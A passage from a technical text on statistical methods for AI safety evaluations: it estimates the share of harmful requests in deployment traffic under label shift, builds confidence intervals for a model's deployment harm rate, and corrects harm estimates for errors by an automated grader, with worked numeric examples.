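So far, the running example has treated the deployment prevalence of 2% as known. In practice, the evaluator has only 100,000 unlabelled requests, of which the request classifier flags 3,760, and must estimate the prevalence from those flags. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), introduced by Lipton and colleagues, provides such estimates for any number of classes. It is called "black box" because it requires the classifier's outputs but no knowledge of how the classifier produces them.

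### From flags to importance weights

Let ŷ be the classifier's output for a request, either "flagged" or "not flagged".

1. Under label shift the classifier's error rates carry over to deployment, because its output depends only on the text: q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y).
2. Every request is either harmful or benign, so the share of each output in deployment is an average over the classes: q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y).
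3. Writing q(y) as p(y) times the importance weight w(y) gives q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) w(y).
4. There is one such equation for each possible output. Together they form the linear system μ = Cw, where μ lists the output shares in deployment and C is the confusion matrix, here the share of test requests with each combination of output and true class. Inverting the matrix gives w = C⁻¹μ.

The evaluator estimates C from the labelled test requests and μ from the unlabelled traffic. In the running example, 900 of the 2,000 test requests are harmful and flagged (0.45) and 20 are benign and flagged (0.01). With the unflagged requests treated the same way, the system is

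0.45 w₁ + 0.01 w₀ = 0.0376
0.05 w₁ + 0.49 w₀ = 0.9624.

The solution is w₁ = 0.04 and w₀ = 1.96, the same weights that the known prevalence gave earlier. Each class makes up half of the test set, so these weights correspond to a deployment mix of 2% harmful and 98% benign requests.

BBSE assumes label shift (or at least stable classifier error rates) and a test set that includes every class found in deployment. It also requires an invertible confusion matrix, which for two classes means that the classifier flags harmful and benign requests at different rates. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow.

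The classifier does not need to be accurate. Suppose it flags 60% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones. It would flag 30% of traffic if nothing were harmful, and each percentage point of prevalence adds 0.3 points. A flag rate of 30.6% therefore implies a prevalence of 2%, even though nearly all of the flags are false alarms. A biased classifier does not bias the estimate as long as the evaluator has measured the classifier's bias on requests from outside its training data. But a crude classifier makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 labelled requests per class, this one would give a standard error of almost five percentage points, which is too large to measure a prevalence of 2%.

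### The two-class formula

With two classes, the matrix algebra reduces to one line. Let a be the flagged share in deployment, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Then a = πs + (1 − π)f, and solving for the prevalence gives

π = (a − f) / (s − f).

In the running example this is (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0176 / 0.88 = 2%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. The idea dates back to at least 1966, when an epidemiology paper anticipated the estimator that Lipton and colleagues later proposed. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when s = f, because the flagged share is then the same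 at every prevalence.

Health researchers still use this formula. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of epidemic surveillance, applies it to weekly PCR results and notes that it is asymptotically unbiased if the test's characteristics stay constant, which is the stable-errors condition again. A later section explains how the same formula can correct for an automatic grader's mistakes.

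### The error bound

Let n be the number of labelled test requests, m the number of unlabelled deployment requests and k the number of classes. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

The left side is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, and c is a constant. The term with n comes from estimating the confusion matrix on a finite test set. Its factor ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, reflects how far the deployment mix is from the test mix, and is 3.84 in the running example. The term with m comes from sampling noise in the traffic.

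The factor 1/σ² measures how much inverting the confusion matrix amplifies both kinds of noise. For two equal classes, the smallest eigenvalue σ is half the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. Strictly, the proof needs the smallest singular value, which is nearly the same here. The factor is about 5 in the running example, where σ is 0.44, and about 44 for the crude classifier, where σ is 0.15.

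The bound shows how the error scales, but it is too loose to use as an interval. The proof gives c = 80 and requires n to exceed 80 log n/σ², which is about 3,400 test requests in an example that has 2,000. Even if we ignore that requirement, the bound allows an error of about 2.5 in weights whose true values are 0.04 and 1.96. Getting the guaranteed error below 0.04 would take roughly 17 million labelled requests. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the normal-approximation interval Rogan and Gladen proposed for their estimator also performs poorly. The next section builds a better interval.

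Lipton and colleagues conclude from their analysis that an evaluator who knows nothing about the deployment mix should label equal numbers from each class, and that an evaluator choosing among several classifiers should take the one with the largest σ. Both can be bad advice when harmful requests are known to be rare.

### Why the false-positive rate matters most

The large-sample variance of the estimated prevalence is approximately

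[a(1 − a)/m + π²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and benign test requests. In the running example, the three terms contribute very unequally:

| Quantity estimated | Sample | Standard error it adds to the prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged share | 100,000 deployment requests | 0.07 points |
| Sensitivity | 1,000 harmful test requests | 0.02 points |
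| False-positive rate | 1,000 benign test requests | 0.49 points |
| All three together | | 0.50 points |

An error in the false-positive rate changes the estimated prevalence more than an equal error in the sensitivity, because the false-positive rate applies to the 98% of traffic that is harmless and the sensitivity only to the 2% that is harmful. In the earlier slang example, a one-point error in the false-positive rate moved the estimate by 1.1 points, while a one-point error in the sensitivity would move it by about 0.02 points.

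Ten times as many benign test requests would therefore cut the standard error from 0.50 to 0.17 points. Ten times as many harmful test requests, or ten times as much traffic, would leave it at about 0.5. The extra benign requests must be labelled and run through the classifier, but they take fairly little work because the model under test doesn't have to answer them.

The classifier's threshold also affects the precision of the prevalence estimate. If the evaluator makes the classifier stricter, so that it flags 60% of harmful requests and 0.2% of benign ones, the standard error of the prevalence halves to about 0.25 percentage points. An evaluator who chose the threshold to maximize σ would reject this change, because it lowers σ from 0.44 to 0.30.

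The problem is much worse for rarer categories. OpenAI puts the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts at 0.05%. At that prevalence, an evaluator using the original classifier would need more than 400,000 labelled benign requests to reduce the standard error to half the prevalence.

An error in the prevalence causes a smaller error in the harm rate. In the running example, h₁ exceeds h₀ by 4.9 percentage points, so an error of 0.5 points in the prevalence changes the estimated harm rate, 0.198%, by about 0.025 points.

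### Negative estimates

The formula gives a negative prevalence whenever the flagged share in deployment is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, the classifier flags about 2.09% of traffic, so an evaluator who finds 22 false alarms among 1,000 benign test requests (2.2%) will get a negative estimate. With samples of these sizes, negative estimates occur about four times in ten at this prevalence and almost never at a prevalence of 2%. Estimates above 100% are also possible if the flagged share exceeds the estimated sensitivity. The Bristol Vaccine Centre's software guide *single test* warns about both problems.

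The usual fix is to replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody surveys. Lipton and colleagues also clip negative weights to zero, but they do so because they use the weights to retrain a classifier, and a negative weight would reward it for mistakes. Clipping removes errors in only one direction, so clipped estimates are too high on average. An evaluator who combines weekly estimates should therefore average them before clipping. A clipped estimate of zero is not evidence that there are no harmful requests.

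An estimate far below zero suggests that something is wrong with the inputs. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal-health surveys, describes such results as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the classifier flags only 1% of traffic but 20 of 1,000 benign test requests. Its false-positive rate on real requests can be at most about 1%, and a classifier with that rate would flag 20 or more of the test requests only about 0.3% of the time. More likely, the benign test requests are harder to classify than real ones, which is plausible because some test sets deliberately include safe prompts that look harmful. Using their false-positive rate then makes the prevalence estimate too low, and the error is easy to miss unless the estimate falls below zero.

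### Maximum likelihood with classifier scores

A yes-or-no flag discards information. Many classifiers give a score between 0 and 1, and a request that scores 0.99 is stronger evidence than one that scores 0.51, even if both count as flagged. Maximum-likelihood estimation uses the scores themselves, usually through expectation–maximization (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002. The evaluator starts from a guess at the prevalence and repeats two steps:

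1. Adjust every score to the current guess. If g is the classifier's probability that a request is harmful, and w₁ and w₀ are the weights that the guess implies, the adjusted probability is w₁g / [w₁g + w₀(1 − g)].
2. Average the adjusted probabilities over all deployment requests. The average is the new guess.

If the guessed share of harmful requests is 2%, for example, a score of 0.9 from a classifier calibrated on the evenly split test set becomes 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.196), or about 16%.

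This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the test requests with a score of 0.9 are harmful. Suppose the classifier in the running example gives every flagged request a score of 0.99 and every other request 0.01. In the test set, 97.8% of flagged requests and 9.3% of unflagged ones are harmful, so the scores are overconfident. EM then converges to a prevalence of 2.8%, and more traffic doesn't correct the error. If the evaluator replaces the scores with 0.978 and 0.093, EM converges to 2%, the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

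Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain this agreement in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. Taking probabilities from the confusion matrix is a coarse form of calibration, and BBSE is roughly maximum likelihood with that calibration. They prove that calibrated scores and an invertible confusion matrix are enough for maximum likelihood to converge to the true weights. On simulated data and two image datasets, maximum likelihood with finer calibration had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the alternatives, depending on the size of the shift. With only the confusion-matrix calibration, it did about as well as BBSE, so the gain came from the finer calibration and not from the likelihood method.

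One of Garg and colleagues' simulations resembles this problem because one of its two classes made up only 1% of the deployment data. Maximum likelihood did best there too, but it used the exact class probabilities, which nobody has for real requests.

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) adds a finite-sample guarantee and a robustness result. If a share λ of the traffic comes from neither of the known classes, the bound on the squared error grows by at most a constant times λ. This robustness result is weak when prevalence is low, because the error itself can grow with the square root of λ, which is 10% when λ is 1%. The constants in the proof are as large as 2.1 million, so the guarantee, like the one for BBSE, shows how the error scales but can't supply an interval.

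### Regularized weights

Regularized learning under label shift (RLLS) solves the same equations as BBSE but penalizes weights that are far from 1. This steadies the estimate when data are scarce, but it also pulls the estimate towards the test-set mix, which is a bad target for safety evaluations. In the running example, moving the weights a tenth of the way to 1 would raise the estimated prevalence from 2% to 6.8%.

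Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, compared RLLS and EM with a new method of their own, LEIP. These are the mean squared errors of the weights, in thousandths, under severe shifts on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration and for the confusion matrix:

| Method | Uncalibrated scores | Bias-corrected calibration |
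| --- | --- | --- |
| RLLS | 5.27 | 4.66 |
| EM | 14.06 | 3.16 |
| LEIP | 12.62 | 2.07 |

Bias-corrected calibration rescales all the scores by a common factor and adds a separate adjustment for each class. EM was much worse than RLLS without this calibration and better with it, although EM's advantage disappeared with 4,000 labelled images.

LEIP starts with the classes of the requests that the classifier is most confident about, then works through the rest in order of confidence, updating the class shares as it goes. It had the lowest errors in most of the comparisons with good calibration. But it makes its final estimate by counting the most likely label of each request, which is risky for a rare class that the classifier can't cleanly separate. If the classifier in the running example gives only two scores, every flagged request gets the same label, so LEIP could return 3.76% or 0%, but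 not 2%. Finer scores would reduce this problem, and Zhang and colleagues assume an accurate classifier, but their image experiments provide little evidence about a class as rare as harmful requests.

### Bayesian versions

Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, put prior distributions on the class shares and the classifier's error rates, then update these on the observed counts instead of inverting the matrix. In the running example, the counts are 900 flags among 1,000 harmful test requests, 20 among 1,000 benign ones and 3,760 among 100,000 deployment requests. The posterior never includes a negative prevalence. If the classifier can't tell two classes apart, the data contain no information about how those classes divide their combined share, so the posterior keeps the prior's uncertainty about that split.

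If the classifier had flagged only 1.9% of traffic, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be −0.1%. With flat priors, the posterior for the prevalence has a median of about 0.3% and puts 95% of its probability below about 0.75%, which is more useful than a negative estimate. However, the posterior depends on the prior, and under a flat prior a prevalence of 80% is as plausible as one of 2%. In simulations with varying class shares, the best single estimates from Ziegler and Czyż's method were about as accurate as those from BBSE, so the method's main benefit is that it quantifies uncertainty.

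Bayesian methods may help more when there are many classes, for example if the evaluator splits harmful requests into categories such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, links similar classes so that estimates for those with little data also use information from similar classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, the absolute errors in the class shares added up to 0.22, compared with 0.71 for calibrated maximum likelihood and 1.62 for BBSE. The comparison needs some caution because Kimura also reports a total of 2.10 for EM, which is above the maximum possible difference of 2 between two sets of shares that each add up to 1.

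### Testing whether the mix has changed

After estimating the prevalence, an evaluator may want to check whether it has changed. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of BBSE, two populations have the same class shares exactly when the classifier's outputs have the same distribution in both. The evaluator can therefore run an ordinary two-sample test on the outputs, which is much easier than comparing whole texts. Lipton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, removing some of the fives from one sample. The test kept to its nominal false-alarm rate and, when half of the fives were missing, detected the change more often than a leading test applied directly to the images. It also became more powerful as the classifier improved.

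The test is useful for comparing one month of traffic with the next. Using it to compare a safety test set with traffic is pointless because the difference is already obvious, with the classifier in the running example flagging 46% of the test set and 3.76% of traffic. With 100,000 requests in each month, the test would detect a rise in prevalence from 2% to 2.3% about 86% of the time. It can detect such a small rise even though the prevalence estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points, because most of that error comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which is the same in both months and cancels out of the difference.

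A rejection shows that the classifier's outputs have changed, but it shows a change in prevalence only if the error rates have stayed the same. A rise in the false-positive rate from 2% to 2.3% would increase the flagged share by about as much as in the example above, and the test could not distinguish the two. The size of the change also matters, because with 10 million requests a month the test would detect a rise from 2% to 2.03% just as often.

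Failing to reject is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. If prevalence doubled to 4% while sensitivity fell from 90% to 46%, the classifier would still flag 3.76% of traffic. This could happen if people reword harmful requests to avoid detection, which a later section examines.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a separate check of the label-shift assumption. The evaluator weights the test requests by the estimated importance weights, then compares their average features, such as text embeddings, with those of the traffic. If the assumption holds, the two averages should differ only because of sampling error and error in the weights. Because this check uses the content of the requests, it can detect changes that do not change the flagged share. It would probably reject label shift for most safety test sets, because they contain deliberately difficult prompts. The evaluator then needs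 to measure the classifier's error rates, especially the false-positive rate, on a labelled sample of real traffic.

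## Building the interval for the deployment harm rate

The running example's estimated deployment harm rate is 0.198%, but the earlier interval around it, 0.07% to 0.76%, treated the 2% prevalence as known. The prevalence is itself estimated from three samples (the harmful test requests, the benign test requests and the traffic), so the interval has to allow for errors in all three.

### Why plugging in the prevalence makes the interval too narrow

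The interval for the harm rate is too narrow if the formula treats the estimated prevalence as exact. It is still too narrow if an evaluator allows for sampling noise in the traffic but treats the classifier's measured error rates as exact. In that case, the nominal 95% interval for prevalence is 2% plus or minus 0.13 percentage points. The full standard error is 0.50 points, so the interval contains the true prevalence only about 21% of the time. More traffic makes the coverage worse, because the interval shrinks while the error in the false-positive rate stays the same.

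Ignoring the error in the prevalence makes the harm-rate interval too narrow, by an amount that depends on how well the evaluator knows h₀. In the running example, a single harmful response leaves h₀ so uncertain that including the prevalence error raises the harm rate's standard error by only 3%. But if the evaluator knew that h₀ was exactly 0.1%, the prevalence would be the largest source of error. An interval that ignored it would be half as wide as it should be and would cover the true harm rate about 66% of the time.

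Importance weights cause the same problem. Si, Park and colleagues (*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, 2023) and Li, Han and Ma (*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, 2026) found that treating estimated weights as exact can make prediction sets miss their coverage targets.

### The delta method and the bootstrap

The delta method treats the harm rate as a straight-line function of its inputs near their estimated values, then adds up the variances:

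Var(Ĥ) ≈ π²h₁(1 − h₁)/n₁ + (1 − π)²h₀(1 − h₀)/n₀ + (h₁ − h₀)²Var(π̂).

In the running example, h₁ contributes a standard error of 0.014 percentage points, h₀ contributes 0.098, and the prevalence contributes 0.024. The combined standard error is 0.102 points, and 1.96 standard errors on each side give an interval of −0.002% to 0.40%.

The formula leaves out the covariance between h₁ and the sensitivity, which are both estimated from the same harmful requests. That would matter if the requests the classifier misses were also the ones the model answers. Here the sensitivity has so little influence that the omission doesn't matter.

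The negative lower limit is a warning sign, but the upper limit is the more serious problem. The interval is far too narrow whenever the benign sample contains no harmful responses, just as when the prevalence was known. If the true rates are those in the example, overall coverage is about 65%.

The bootstrap uses simulation instead of the formula. The evaluator draws new counts from binomial distributions with the observed proportions, recalculates the harm rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is about 0.06% to 0.43%. The limits can't be negative if the evaluator clips negative prevalences to zero. But like the delta method, the bootstrap fails when the sample has no harmful responses, because every simulated sample then has none either.

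Epidemiologists ran into these problems in April 2020, when a survey in Santa Clara County, California, used an imperfect antibody test to estimate how many residents had had COVID-19. Of 3,300 volunteers, 50 tested positive, as did 2 of 401 blood samples from before the pandemic and 103 of 122 samples from confirmed patients. The same calculation as for a request classifier gave an estimated prevalence of 1.2%. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, simulated 100,000 surveys with these sample sizes and rates. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true prevalence 90.4% of the time with the delta method and 89.5% with the bootstrap. Coverage fell sharply with fewer pre-pandemic samples or a lower share of positive tests.

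The two methods can also disagree with each other. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the survey in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, using slightly different data on the test's accuracy. The delta method, applied on a log-odds scale to avoid negative values, gave an interval of 0.20% to 3.50%, while the bootstrap gave 0.00% to 1.93%.

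A more efficient estimator would not fix this. Lee and colleagues' estimator for averages under label shift has the smallest possible large-sample variance, but its interval also relies on a large-sample approximation.

### A finite-sample interval from five counts

The three-step method for a known prevalence extends to an unknown one. The harm rate depends on five binomial proportions, and the evaluator computes a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for each:

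| Quantity | Count | 99% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged share of traffic, a | 3,760 of 100,000 | 3.61% to 3.92% |
| Sensitivity, s | 900 of 1,000 | 87.3% to 92.3% |
| False-positive rate, f | 20 of 1,000 | 1.04% to 3.44% |
| Harm rate on harmful requests, h₁ | 50 of 1,000 | 3.39% to 7.05% |
| Harm rate on benign requests, h₀ | 1 of 1,000 | 0.0005% to 0.74% |

Each interval has at most a 1% chance of missing its true value, so all five contain their true values with probability at least 95%, even if the errors are correlated.

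The prevalence, (a − f)/(s − f), rises with the flagged share and falls as either the sensitivity or the false-positive rate rises. Its limits are therefore

lower: (3.61% − 3.44%) / (92.3% − 3.44%) ≈ 0.19%
upper: (3.92% − 1.04%) / (87.3% − 1.04%) ≈ 3.34%.

The harm rate rises with h₁ and h₀, and it rises with the prevalence as long as h₁ exceeds h₀. That is true everywhere in these intervals, since the lowest plausible h₁ (3.39%) is above the highest plausible h₀ (0.74%). So the limits for the harm rate are

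lower: 0.0019 × 3.39% + 0.9981 × 0.0005% ≈ 0.007%
upper: 0.0334 × 7.05% + 0.9666 × 0.74% ≈ 0.95%.

If the intervals for h₁ and h₀ overlapped, the evaluator would calculate each end of the deployment harm rate interval with both prevalence limits and keep the more extreme result. If the lower prevalence limit were negative, the evaluator could replace it with zero without losing coverage.

The resulting interval, 0.007% to 0.95%, is very wide, with an upper limit about 140 times the lower one. It establishes that the deployment harm rate is below 1%, compared with the raw test result of 2.55%, but gives almost no information about how far below. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in Clopper–Pearson intervals for a model's harm probability, because getting a lower limit above zero takes an extremely large number of samples when harm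 is rare.

This assumes the 100,000 requests are a simple random sample of traffic. An evaluator who samples some products or countries more heavily has to weight the flags, and the binomial interval for the flagged share no longer applies. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) develops intervals for prevalence in that situation.

### Making the interval less cautious

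Like the three-step interval, the five-count interval allows for every quantity taking its worst value at once, so it probably covers the true rate much more than 95% of the time. For prevalence, DiCiccio and colleagues tested the equivalent three-count interval, which they call a projection interval. It covered the true value in essentially every simulated survey and was on average 46% longer than the delta-method interval.

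They and Cai and colleagues also tried test inversion, which examines candidate values of the prevalence one at a time. Cai and colleagues' version works like this:

1. Compute a 99.9% interval for each of the three measured rates.
2. For a candidate prevalence, list a fine grid of combinations of the three rates that lie in those intervals and imply that prevalence.
3. Simulate the survey at each grid point and calculate how often the result is at least as far from the candidate as the real one.
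4. Keep the candidate if this probability reaches 4.7% at any grid point. The missing 0.3% covers the chance that one of the three intervals is wrong.

The gain was small for methods with a finite-sample guarantee. In DiCiccio and colleagues' simulations, their interval with this guarantee still covered the true prevalence 99.8% of the time and was 40% to 53% longer than the delta-method interval, depending on a tuning choice. Versions without the guarantee were about as long as the delta-method interval and covered the true prevalence 93% to 97% of the time. Neither paper extends test inversion to a harm rate, which would need a grid over four unknown rates instead of two.

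An easier option is to change how the five quantities share the 5% chance of error. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can allocate the whole 5% to that side. Doing so with an equal split lowers the limit from 0.95% to 0.86%. Giving h₀ 3 percentage points and the other four quantities 0.5 each lowers it to 0.75%. The evaluator must fix the split before seeing the data, because choosing it afterward to get the lowest limit would invalidate the guarantee.

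### Where more labels help most

As when the prevalence is known, most of the upper limit (0.72 of the 0.95 points) comes from benign requests. The table gives the interval after a tenfold increase in each kind of data, assuming the observed proportions stay the same.

| Data | Prevalence | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.19% to 3.34% | 0.007% to 0.95% |
| 10 times the traffic | 0.30% to 3.21% | 0.011% to 0.94% |
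| 10 times the harmful test requests | 0.19% to 3.26% | 0.009% to 0.90% |
| 10 times the benign test requests, for the classifier only | 1.35% to 2.64% | 0.046% to 0.91% |
| 10 times the benign test requests, with the model's responses graded | 1.35% to 2.64% | 0.083% to 0.39% |

Running 9,000 more benign requests through the classifier alone raises the lower limit more than sixfold but barely changes the upper one. To lower the upper limit, the evaluator also has to run those requests through the model and grade the responses.

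They need to be new requests, because repeated responses to the same prompts are not independent. For this reason, *Membrane* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents, computes its intervals from a single pass over its test prompts instead of pooling its three runs.

If the evaluator can afford only 2,000 test requests in total, the delta-method variance suggests a better split than 1,000 of each. The variance is smallest when the number of requests in each class is proportional to the square root of that class's contribution per request. In the running example this means about 240 harmful and 1,760 benign requests, and the standard error falls from 0.102 to 0.081 points. Counting only the errors in h₁ and h₀, benign requests deserve more than half of the labels whenever

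h₀/h₁ > [π/(1 − π)]², approximately.

With a prevalence of 2% and an h₁ of 5%, the threshold for h₀ is about 0.002%, or one harmful response in 50,000 benign requests. Below that rate, sampling more harmful requests narrows the interval more than sampling more benign ones.

This rule uses rates that the evaluator doesn't know in advance, so a small pilot test has to supply them. If the pilot finds no harmful responses to benign requests, the rule would wrongly assign no labels to benign requests. The rule is also designed only to estimate the overall harm rate, so an evaluator who wants to know how the model handles weapons requests in particular still needs plenty of those.

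### Many categories of harm

Splitting harmful requests into classes such as fraud, self-harm and weapons makes the stability assumptions more plausible, but each class's share no longer has a simple formula. The evaluator must solve the system Cw = μ from the previous section, where C is the confusion matrix, μ lists the classifier's output shares in traffic and w contains the importance weights. With K classes, C has K² entries and μ has K. Si and colleagues and Li and colleagues both start by computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for every entry of C and μ, with error probabilities that add up to the total they allow.

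Si and colleagues then solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard school method, but with intervals in place of numbers:

1. Subtract a multiple of the first equation from each of the others, so that the first weight disappears from them. Do the same for the second weight, and so on, until the last equation contains only one weight.
2. At each subtraction, choose the endpoints that make the result as small as possible for the lower limit, and as large as possible for the upper limit.
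3. Solve the last equation for its weight, then work backwards through the others.

The resulting interval for each weight is valid as long as the lower limits on the matrix's diagonal stay above zero at every step. Si and colleagues expect this when the classifier is accurate on every class. If this condition fails, their algorithm returns no interval.

The weakness of interval elimination is that it can use two different values for the same quantity in one calculation. Li and colleagues give an example with two classes in which one entry of the confusion matrix lies between 0 and 0.1. To find the lower limit for a weight, the method sets that entry to 0.1 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator, although no single matrix can have both values. This gives a lower limit of 1/9, but the smallest weight that any allowed matrix can produce is 2/17.

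Their alternative avoids solving the equations. It keeps every set of non-negative weights that fits the data for some allowed choice of C and μ. Let Lᵢⱼ and Uᵢⱼ be the lower and upper limits for the entries of C, and lᵢ and uᵢ the limits for the output shares. Because no weight is negative, the left side of equation i is smallest when all its entries are at their lower limits and largest when they are at their upper limits. The weights fit if that range overlaps the interval for the output share, which requires

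Σⱼ Lᵢⱼwⱼ ≤ uᵢ and Σⱼ Uᵢⱼwⱼ ≥ lᵢ for every output i.

Li and colleagues prove that these inequalities describe the region exactly. They find the range of a weight by minimizing and maximizing it over the region. Both problems are linear programs, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear, and standard software solves them quickly. They also prove that the resulting interval is never wider than the one from interval elimination. This holds because elimination, when it works, produces a box containing every solution, and the linear programs find the smallest such box.

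In simulations with 2 to 500 classes, the elimination intervals were on average about 1.2 times as long as the linear-programming intervals for two classes, and about 1,900 times as long for 200 or more. The second ratio is so large mostly because elimination breaks down with that many classes. For 500 classes, the linear programs took 1.72 seconds and elimination took 0.26. The linear-programming intervals were also consistently shorter on four text and image datasets, with 56 combinations of shift and sample size and 1,000 repetitions of each.

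### From weights to a harm rate

Li and colleagues apply their region to prediction sets, which a later section covers. They do not use it to bound a harm rate, but that takes only one more step. Let gⱼ be the joint harm rate of class j, meaning the share of all test requests that belong to class j and receive a harmful response. Under label shift and with a fixed model,

H_Q = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ.

In the running example this gives 0.198%. The evaluator also computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each gⱼ, which brings the number of intervals to K² + 2K. The upper limit for the harm rate is the largest value of Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ over the region, with every gⱼ at its upper limit. The lower limit is the smallest value, with every gⱼ at its lower limit. The evaluator finds each limit by solving a linear program. If all the individual intervals contain their true values, the true harm rate lies between the two limits.

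Optimizing over the region itself is important because optimizing over the box of separate weight intervals can give a looser bound. Suppose the classifier shows that fraud and weapons requests together make up at most 3% of traffic but can't tell them apart, and h is at most 7% for each. Over the region, they contribute at most 0.03 × 7% = 0.21% to the harm rate. The box lets both categories reach 3% at once, which doubles the bound to 0.42%.

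An evaluator who chose the number of test requests in each class, as in the running example, knows the test shares p(y) exactly, so the intervals for C should come from the error rates within each class, multiplied by those shares. The evaluator can also add the constraint Σⱼ p(j)wⱼ = 1, which makes the deployment shares sum to 100%. Li and colleagues' region omits this constraint, but the constraint is linear, so the problem remains a linear program. With two classes and 99% intervals for the same five proportions, the program returns exactly the interval found above, 0.007% to 0.95%.

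The earlier split into ten harmful subclasses of 100 requests each needed eleven intervals, one for each subclass and one for the benign class. The same split needs 143 intervals here, which raises the upper limit for a subclass with no harmful responses from about 6% to about 8%.

Two of Li and colleagues' practical fixes are unsuitable for a harm rate. First, when a class is so rare in the test set that its weight has no upper limit, they cap the weight at 500. If the true weight is higher, the cap would invalidate the upper limit. The constraint on the shares avoids this risk by capping each weight at 1/p(j). Second, when no set of non-negative weights fits the data, they set the affected weight to zero, which could amount to reporting that a category of harmful requests doesn't occur. If the assumptions hold, there is at most a 5% chance that no such weights fit (with 95% intervals),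 so an evaluator who finds this should suspect that the classifier's error rates have changed.

A violation of the label shift assumption does not always show up this way. In one simulation, Li and colleagues increased the variance within every class by 20% in deployment. Prediction sets based on their region, with a target of 90%, had 91.3% coverage with a sample size of 50 but only 87.5% with 100,000. The region from the small samples happened to be wide enough to offset the violation. A harm-rate interval can have the same problem, because more data narrows it around the rate the assumptions imply, even if those assumptions are wrong.

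## Correcting for errors by the automated grader

So far we have assumed that every harmful response was counted correctly. In practice, people label only a few responses, and an automated grader, usually another language model, labels the rest. The effect of the grader's mistakes depends on how common harmful responses are, so a grader that looks accurate on the test set can still give a badly wrong estimate of the harm rate in deployment.

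### One grader at two harm rates

Suppose the grader's sensitivity u is 90% and its false-positive rate v is 0.5% (a specificity of 99.5%). If the true harm rate is H, the grader reports

R = Hu + (1 − H)v.

| | Test set | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True harm rate | 2.55% | 0.20% |
| Correctly flagged | 2.30 points | 0.18 points |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.49 points | 0.50 points |
| Reported harm rate | 2.78% | 0.68% |
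| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 73% |

On the test set, the harmful responses the grader misses partly offset its false alarms, and the reported rate is off by less than a tenth. In deployment there are few harmful responses to miss but almost as many false alarms as before, so the reported rate is more than three times the true rate.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues show that false positives and false negatives cancel exactly when the true rate is v/(v + 1 − u), which is 4.8% for this grader. Below that rate, the grader overstates harm. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, shows the same pattern. Its grader had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its errors cancel at a rate of about 20%. The correction moved raw rates of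 around 20% by less than one percentage point and changed raw rates of 5% to 8% the most.

Real safety graders can have higher false-positive rates than the one in the example. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) checked its grader against 624 responses labelled by an author and found 98.6% accuracy, with 6 of 258 safe responses flagged and 3 of 366 harmful ones missed. At a true harm rate of 0.2%, a grader with those error rates would flag about 2.5% of responses, and over 90% of its flags would be wrong. The estimated false-positive rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only six false alarms, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.9% to 5%.

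### The corrected rate and its interval

Solving the equation above for H gives H = (R − v)/(u − v), which is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to responses instead of requests. Lee and colleagues estimate u and v from a calibration set, a sample of responses labelled by both people and the grader. Their approximate variance for the corrected rate uses the earlier formula for the variance of the prevalence, with the grader's flags and error rates replacing the request classifier's. The small-sample adjustment mentioned earlier adds about two imaginary flags and two imaginary non-flags to the graded sample, and one of each to both calibration groups. It also shifts the interval's centre slightly.

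Suppose the true harm rate is 0.2% and the grader flags 679 of 100,000 deployment responses. In calibration, it flagged 5 of 1,000 safe responses and 180 of 200 harmful ones. An interval from the raw flags runs from 0.63% to 0.73%, which excludes the true rate. The corrected estimate is 0.2%, but its standard error is 0.25 percentage points, and Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 0% to 0.63%. As with the prevalence, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Labelling ten times as many safe responses would reduce the standard error to 0.08 percentage points.

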